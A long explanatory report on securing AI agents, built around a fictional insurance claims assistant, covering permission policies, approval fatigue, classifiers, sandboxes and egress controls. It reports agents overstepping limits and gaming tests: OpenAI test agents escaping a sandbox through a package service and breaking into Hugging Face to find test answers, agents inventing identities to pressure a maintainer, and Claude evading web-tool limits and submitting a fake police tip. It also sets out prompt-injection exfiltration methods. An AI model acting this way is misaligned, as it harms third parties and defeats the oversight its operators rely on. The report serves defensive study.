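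The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the rate to zero.

The test approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user, which makes the 1.0% more impressive. It also means that the mathematical guarantee played no part in the result, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies against the benchmark's attacks. With approvals switched on, only 6% of policy changes would have needed the user's approval.

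The guarantee limits which actions the agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that permitted actions have good outcomes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on the policy being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission. For example, if Priya asks the assistant to recommend a garage, a hidden instruction can make it choose the attacker's garage using only tool calls that the policy allows.

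### Who writes the rules

Developers of ordinary apps can list the permissions an app needs because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this is harder for agents. A user might ask an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose the right to comment, but its context window still contains any untrusted text it read earlier.

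The insurer's problem is easier because its handlers make the same few kinds of request every day. Its security team can write one policy template for sending an estimate, and ordinary software can fill in the claim number from Priya's screen and the address from the customer database. No model needs to write the policy for these routine requests, but unusual ones would need something like Progent, or a handler would have to do them by hand.

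Company-wide rules should override anything written for a task. OpenAI (2026) sets requirements for its own staff's use of Codex that users can't override. It also has rules for individual commands, each with a pattern, a decision and a written justification. One rule lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. The justification helps whoever later has to decide whether the rule is still needed.

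Ordinary users may not be the best people to write an agent's permission rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

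The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Its participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The study suggests that the insurer shouldn't leave its handlers to write the rules, though it doesn't show that rules written by a security team would do badly.

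Permission rules also depend on knowing what each tool does. Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool that its provider has marked as destructive, which helps only if the provider is honest. Yan built software that classifies tools from their names and descriptions, and its main label agreed with human reviewers for 90% of 100 unfamiliar tools. But a malicious provider could mislead the software by describing a harmful tool as harmless.

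### How rules go stale

A permission rule can become outdated. For example, the insurer's rules might still let the assistant email estimates to a garage that has since been sold. People also widen permissions over time for convenience. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button silently extends what an agent may do, because it applies a decision about one command to later ones.

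Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another common language to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

The insurer can give every rule an owner and an expiry date, so that a forgotten rule eventually blocks something and somebody has to review it. Where possible, a rule should also look up a current value instead of storing a copy. For example, a rule that refers to "the claimant's registered address" stays correct when the claimant moves, provided that the insurer properly checks address changes.

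### When a summary replaces the user's words

A policy written from the user's request is reliable only if the software knows what the user said, and in long sessions it may not. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the agent's software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. A system that looks for the user's request in those messages can therefore mistake summarised text from an attacker's document for the user's own words.

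In one experiment, a user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number but contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. When Progent derived a new policy from the summary, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a stronger model wrote the policy. A policy derived from the user's messages never allowed that payment.

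The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting planted instructions. They flagged 219 of the 220 attackers' account numbers and addresses that arrived with instructions and that they kept. But a bare account number in a notice looks the same whether it comes from a landlord or a thief. Fei and colleagues prove that this limits every system that sees only the text. Let p_real be the chance that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and p_forged the chance for a forged one. Then

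p_real - p_forged ≤ d,

where d measures how different genuine and forged notices are as text, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, d is zero, and the system has to allow both payments equally often. A better summary can't change that.

Progent normally writes its policy once per session, and a later summary can't alter the user's first request. This was too rigid, so Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request. Agents then completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 when the policy stayed the same all session.

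Their solution is to store the user's messages separately, with a cryptographic tag that reveals any change. The policy writer receives only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 replayed benchmark sessions with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent read the summary. The researchers haven't yet built the method into a working product. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's automatic reviewer so that it treats summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's.

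Neither change helps if Priya tells the assistant to pay whatever account the garage's letter gives. The insurer would do better to take the account number from its own verified records, which no email or summary can alter.

### Asking a person

Some actions are too varied for fixed rules, so many products ask the user to approve them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier.

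To test how often people catch dangerous requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, but this doesn't explain the decline within sessions as easily.

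Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

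An agent can ask for approval less often if it runs in a sandbox. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84% by running it in a sandbox where it can change files in the project folder but can't use the network by default. This is safer than an "always allow" button because the sandbox still limits what unreviewed commands can do.

### Letting a model approve

Another remedy is to have a second model review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks those that look dangerous or exceed what the user authorised. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain an injection. Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the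 built-in default on every plan in recent versions.

Anthropic reported that an early version of the classifier let through 17% of overeager actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If an agent attempted 10 overeager actions among 10,000 tool calls, the classifier would miss about two of them and block about 40 harmless calls. The 17% is less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 real overeager actions, rather than 10,000 real calls, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

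In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

Vague requests are therefore a severe test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a job without saying exactly which one. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 81% of the actions that should have been blocked went through. Some were file edits that the classifier never checks, but it also missed 70% of the actions it checked that should have been blocked. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checks work better with an explicit statement of what the user authorised.

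Auto mode did much better than manual approval in Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions.

Anthropic's auto mode doesn't reliably limit the damage, because it relies on the user's messages to decide what is authorised. *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction to make a call in the user's own message, and auto mode allowed every call tested. An employee who pastes in a malicious prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, gives the same kind of authorisation. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets or code to outsiders, even if the user asks. The classifier is still a model that can misjudge what a command does, and Anthropic describes auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

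### Approvals worth asking for

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This works only if review requests are rare enough for each one to get proper attention.

An action that needs approval should also be hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate gives system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. It advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The insurer doesn't need to ask Priya about a note she can delete later, but it should ask before paying money it may never get back. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be reversed.

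Finally, the person approving an action has to understand it. Programmers can often read a shell command, but Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead. People also seem to judge a whole plan more critically than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, show the exact action and its overall consequence, and make claims that the user can check. If a letter asks the insurer to pay Mrs Okafor's settlement into a new account, Priya should see the amount, the old and new account numbers, the letter itself and the phone number already on file. She can then call Mrs Okafor before deciding. Her approval should cover only that amount and that account,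 so that the payment system refuses the transfer if the assistant later changes either.

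## What does a sandbox protect, and how do sandboxes fail?

A policy check can compare an email address with a list, but it can't easily determine what a program will do. When Priya asks the insurer's assistant to total the repair costs in a spreadsheet, the assistant writes a short program and calls the code runner. Once the policy allows that call, the program can do anything its account has permission to do. On an ordinary server, it could read other files, start more programs and connect to the internet. A sandbox restricts the program while it runs, so nobody has to predict the code's behavior beforehand.

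### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much contact the code inside has with the kernel of the host, the computer running the sandbox.

An operating-system sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program, but the host's kernel refuses some of its requests, such as writing outside one folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. This kind of sandbox starts quickly, and the agent can use the programs already on the developer's computer. But the code still makes requests directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let the code escape.

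A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and the network, but those programs still use the host's kernel. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026, agents in a security test used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host.

Google's gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host, so code in the container can reach fewer kernel flaws. The extra step slows some programs down.

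A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor shares the processor and memory of the real computer, called the host, among the virtual machines. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Running a second operating system takes extra time and memory.

| Type | What the code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
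|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Very little | The kernel, the installed programs and any files it may read |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same view, and a substitute kernel for most requests | The kernel, through a smaller set of requests |
| Virtual machine | A kernel, files and processes | The hypervisor and the hardware |

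Code running in any of these sandboxes can also use whatever the operator connects to the sandbox. If the insurer gives a virtual machine access to the folder of customer files, the code inside can read those files without bypassing any protection.

Anthropic's engineers write that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. A sandbox that restricts only files still lets an agent that follows a malicious instruction send out any secret it can read. One that restricts only the network lets the agent alter files outside the sandbox, such as a script that another program will later run with full network access. Claude Code's sandbox limits writes to the project folder and sends all network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination. The same limits apply to any programs that sandboxed code starts.

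The sandbox restricts reading less than writing. According to Anthropic, it allows reads by default, so code inside it may be able to read a password file elsewhere on the computer unless the user blocks access. In that case, only the network rule prevents the file from being sent to an attacker.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer. In the web version of Claude Code, Claude has full use of a cloud server, but the credential for the user's code repository stays outside that server. A broker checks which branch of the project Claude is trying to change before adding the real credential to the request.

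An agent can also learn a lot from ordinary traces in its sandbox. In April 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported an experiment that ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The insurer's engineers should therefore treat user names, old logs and leftover files in a sandbox as data the agent can reach.

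### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent has to do and who uses it.

| Product | Boundary | What the agent's code can reach | Main cost | Skill the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat product | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, deleted after the session | Files in that session | No lasting workspace | None |
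| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder for writing, and more if the user approves | Little delay, but frequent decisions | Enough to judge shell commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has selected | Starting a full virtual machine | Enough to choose the folders |

The chat product's container protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' sessions apart. Most of the work before launch was therefore traditional security engineering, such as configuring networks and checking how internal services identify each other.

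Claude Code is more useful to a programmer because it works on the real project with the real tools, but it can also run commands outside its sandbox. A process with greater privileges, itself outside the sandbox, decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without protection.

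The first version of Cowork had no such process. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component was permitted to make exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, which are programs that give Claude extra tools, partly because some of them need to work with other software on the user's computer.

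The virtual machine still controls the files and network that Claude's code can use, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. However, a local tool server now runs on the host like any other installed program, and the virtual machine doesn't limit it. Anthropic lets each company's administrators decide which of these servers to allow, so a company that approves them carelessly can lose much of the virtual machine's benefit.

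The temporary container suits the insurer's spreadsheet job best of the three designs. The insurer can't expect claims handlers to judge shell commands, and adding up repair costs doesn't need a lasting workspace. The software can copy one spreadsheet into the container, run the code, copy the answer out and delete the container. A malicious formula in the spreadsheet could still produce a wrong total, but it couldn't reach the original spreadsheet or any other claim.

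### Failures at the edges

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. An attacker has added a settings file with a command that Claude Code runs automatically. When the developer opens the project, Claude Code reads the settings, runs the command, and only then prompts the developer to confirm that they trust the folder.

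Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, because a stranger may have written the files even though they are already on the computer.

Symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files, cause a different problem because most programs follow them automatically. Suppose the assistant may read the Okafor folder, and somebody puts a link there named "estimate" that points to the Harris medical report. If the software checks the path before following the link, it finds a file in a permitted folder and then opens the Harris report. Anthropic warns that software must work out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed. It must also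 open the same file that it checked, since code in the sandbox might be able to change the link between the check and the opening.

### Losing sight of the agent

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to detect suspicious behaviour, such as a spreadsheet program suddenly copying thousands of files. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the monitoring software, which could detect only a single process and not the work Claude was doing inside it.

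Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Logs can help an investigator find out which files an agent opened, but they don't stop the agent from opening them. They may also look normal if the agent used only approved tools.

The insurer could also run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained full control there might switch it off. The agent would have a harder time interfering with monitoring at the boundary. Even if the insurer can't see inside the virtual machine, it can count the files that enter and the connections that leave, and stop the machine when either number is far above normal.

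### Standard parts and home-made parts

Anthropic concludes from its failures that the weakest layer is the one a company built itself. Its hypervisors, gVisor, and seccomp (a Linux feature that filters system calls) have all been dependable. In its most consequential incident, its own proxy failed, letting files leave through an approved destination. The startup flaws in Claude Code were also in Anthropic's own software.

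Anthropic's explanation is that well-resourced attackers had been testing the standard components since long before AI agents existed. This is plausible, and a good reason not to write a new hypervisor. But the evidence is one company's account of three products, and the standard and home-made parts had different jobs. The hypervisor only has to keep code inside a boundary, which is the same task for every customer. Anthropic's own software controlled which exceptions were allowed, such as which settings to load and which traffic to let out. The insurer has to make those decisions itself, because they depend on its own files and business partners. It can buy standard isolation components and spend most of its testing on the exceptions it allows.

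A widely used product can also be a poor boundary if its makers designed it for another purpose, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release, and it turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that stores and supplies software packages.

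The agents got out through this package service by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. They were trying to cheat on their test and guessed that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They broke into parts of its live systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

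Many of the test workloads shared one credential for the package service. This was convenient because every agent needed the same packages, but it had the same drawbacks as the insurer's shared account. In late June, agents started with this credential and gained administrator rights over the whole service.

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
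| Around 26 May | An internal team observed agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of incident response were not aware of its significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to the security test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package service | They took it offline, revoked credentials and stopped giving new workloads the shared one |
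| 7 July | Security tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the package service | None yet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | None yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI investigated, connected the two incidents on 20 July and stopped the tests |

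Eleven days passed between the agents' escape on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. The alert came from their activity in OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not been active in those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice.

The response on 5 July was sensible, but it addressed only the flaw that the agents had just used. The package service remained the most promising way out of the sandbox, and the agents found another flaw in it within days.

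On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. One control, OpenAI's network rules, worked as intended and blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package service, which had the outside access that the agent lacked.

OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customer data or the operation of its products. This statement covers only OpenAI's customers, and the agents also read small amounts of private data at Hugging Face. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

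### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and is restricting outbound access to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed internet access, either directly or through another service. Tasks that need web material can use only a service that supplies cached copies. Workloads also can't change their own network limits, which matters because on 19 July agents had gained enough control to create new routes into OpenAI's cloud systems.

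OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. It is designing the system on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any single machine or service, including through a flaw nobody knows about yet.

OpenAI has also changed who has to act on an alert and how quickly. Models now monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of something worrying. Staff are on call day and night for the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the scanning on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

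OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight about a known incident, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

### Why layers must fail independently

As with filters, multiplying the failure rates of two layers of containment is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose the insurer has a virtual machine and a network filter, and each fails 1% of the time. The chance that both fail is

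P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The second factor is 1% if the layers have nothing in common, and 100% if a single flaw defeats both.

Real layers usually fall in between. In the table below, each layer still fails 1% of the time, but some of those failures have a common cause that defeats both layers, and the rest are independent.

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Chance that both layers fail |
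|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

Even if only one failure in ten has a common cause, the combined risk is about 11 times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers with the same weakness doesn't help much. If half the failures have a common cause, no number of such layers can bring the risk below 0.5%.

Causes that can make several safeguards fail at once are easy to overlook. Two containers on one machine depend on the same kernel. A filter and a sandbox may read their settings from the same file, or one administrator's password may be able to turn off both. In Claude Code, a prompt injection that gets past the model's defenses can also lead to a command running outside the sandbox, so those defenses and the sandbox aren't fully independent.

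Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two outside the virtual machine's kernel and four inside it. An agent that took full control of that kernel could defeat all four inner mechanisms together, leaving only the outer two, so the six provide less protection than six independent layers would. Anthropic planned for such a takeover and kept the inner four simple.

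Even independent layers protect less over time if breaks go unrepaired. The agents at OpenAI had weeks to build on what they found. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of breaking each of two independent layers, and a broken layer stays broken until somebody repairs it. After 100 days without repairs, each layer has a 63% chance of being broken, and there is a 40% chance that both are. If the insurer finds and repairs every break by the end of the day, the agent has to break both layers on the same day, which has a 0.01% chance of happening on any given day and about a 1% chance over the 100 days. Same-day repair therefore makes it about 40 times less likely that both layers will be broken at once, even though neither layer is harder to break.

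### Harm outside an unbroken sandbox

A sandbox can also fail to prevent harm without being breached. In late July 2026, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

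Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions aren't reliable estimates of rates in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters and the runs were not independent. Some later agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left online.

No agent tried to escape from AISI's virtual machines, so the incident did not test whether the machines would have withstood an attack. They protected AISI's other systems, but the open internet connection left everyone outside AISI exposed.

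The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. AISI paused its riskiest tests until this work was finished, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

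In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, by contrast, the internet access was accidental, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The people who set up the test had intended to isolate Claude in a sandbox, but that isolation was not in place.

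Discovering how often this had happened took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of records the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Testing the boundary before each run is a precaution that takes much less work. A small program inside the sandbox tries to make a forbidden connection, and an alarm goes off if it succeeds. OpenAI is adding automated checks of this kind.

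On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, some involving websites of US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

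The link-shortening cases resemble the problem with symbolic links, because a shortened web address leads to another address just as a symbolic link leads to another file. A tool that checks only the address it receives can therefore reach a site it would have refused to visit directly. The form submission is harder to deal with because it can look to a network filter like any other visit to the same site. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the form contained an invented tip to the police, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests.

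### From evaluations to ordinary offices

In some ways, the danger to a normal business is smaller than these incidents suggest. The most serious ones happened in tests where models were asked to break into systems with safeguards switched off. OpenAI also gave its agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI found that agents turned to forbidden methods more often when tasks were harder and when the agents worked on them for longer.

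In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions its customers use. The models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

One of the early warnings at OpenAI came from an ordinary office task. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open. It tried to break into the package service to get them, and failed. A claims handler could easily set the same kind of task by asking the assistant to check a spreadsheet against invoices in a folder it has no permission to read. Some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October came from the company's internal use of Claude, so this behaviour isn't limited to tests, although the examples are milder.

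Newer models won't necessarily behave better. AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The security measures apply to offices more directly than the frequency of the incidents does. Much of the advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, would suit live business systems, although the guidance expressly doesn't cover them. That advice includes using short-lived credentials, rehearsing an emergency shutdown and not relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. The insurer should know who is allowed to switch off the assistant outside office hours, and how handlers will answer claimants while it is off.

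A business can also isolate a container more easily than a research laboratory can. OpenAI's agents needed a package service because different tasks called for different software. The insurer's assistant does similar calculations every day, so engineers can install the necessary software in the container beforehand and give it no package service or network connection.

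## How does data leave through permitted channels?

The container that totals the insurer's spreadsheets doesn't need a network connection, but the assistant as a whole does. It has to receive and answer claimants' emails, and handlers may want it to look up repair prices on the web. Any of these connections can also carry data out. Egress controls limit the outbound connections a system can make, but they have to leave some open, and attackers have repeatedly used connections that somebody had deliberately allowed.

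### Ways out of a working deployment

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the full address of every request. If an attacker gets the assistant to request an address on the attacker's site with a claimant's account number added to the end, the number appears in the attacker's log, regardless of what page comes back.

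| Way out | How the data leaves | What makes the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | In the address, or in the contents of the request | The agent's own software |
| Image in a reply | In the image's address, as soon as the reply appears | The reader's browser or mail program |
| Link in a reply | In the link's address, when somebody clicks | The reader's browser |
| Email | In the text or an attachment | The mail server |
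| Shared document | In text that an outsider can open | The document service |
| Connected app | In a search or a record that reaches the app's operator | The agent's software or the app |

A network rule around the code runner covers only connections that start there, so it doesn't stop a handler's browser from loading an image in the assistant's reply. Links can also leak data without a click. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch link previews, so an agent that answers through one of them can leak data as soon as it replies.

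A message can leak data even when it goes only to the user, who already has access to that data. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

If a supplier runs the agent, the insurer may not be able to see the connection, so the supplier has to provide the egress control. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's monitoring of its own computers could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

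### Refusing connections by default

The safest starting point is to block every outbound connection and then permit the few that the work needs. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with warning the model. They gave an agent a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the key to an attacker. Without defences, the agent leaked the key in all 30 runs. With a firm warning in its instructions and tags marking the page as untrusted, it still leaked the key in 17 of 30. An allowlist of four domains (site names) blocked every attempt, although the agent tried to send the key in every run.

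The agent used a small, seven-billion-parameter model, and today's best models would resist far more of these attacks. The researchers also chose an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the allowlist. The experiment shows that an allowlist works when the model has been completely fooled, but it doesn't test what happens when the attacker can use a permitted site.

Checking the content of requests is less dependable. Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the key into four-character pieces and send each in a separate request. This cut the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data from 97% to 26%. The extra steps also made the attack fail more often, but a filter that looks for whole keys in single requests would miss many of the attacks that worked. Reading the agent's answers would rarely reveal the leak either, because in 95% of successful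 attacks the answer to the user looked harmless.

Engineers usually enforce an allowlist with a proxy, a program through which all outbound traffic must pass. A simple proxy checks only the destination. A stricter one also checks whose credential the request carries and what operation it would perform. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant use an online catalogue of car parts. The proxy could permit requests to the catalogue only if they use the insurer's own credential and look up a price by part number. It would refuse requests to post a review or message a supplier, even though they go to the same site.

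The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check the credential and the operation, because encryption hides everything except the site's name. Access to decrypted traffic makes the proxy a valuable target. The proxy also has to check redirects, such as shortened links, and control name lookups. A computer looks up a site's address through a name server before connecting, and an attacker who runs the name server for a domain can read data placed in the name being looked up, even if the proxy then blocks the connection.

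### The Claude Cowork disclosure

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to steal files from it. Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every site but allowed Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. That API also lets any customer upload files to their own account.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate from the folder, without anyone having to approve any step. The proxy let the request through because its destination was approved, and the attacker could then open the document.

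PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic has since put a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software. Claude can presumably still upload a file with the session's token, but the file goes to the user's own account.

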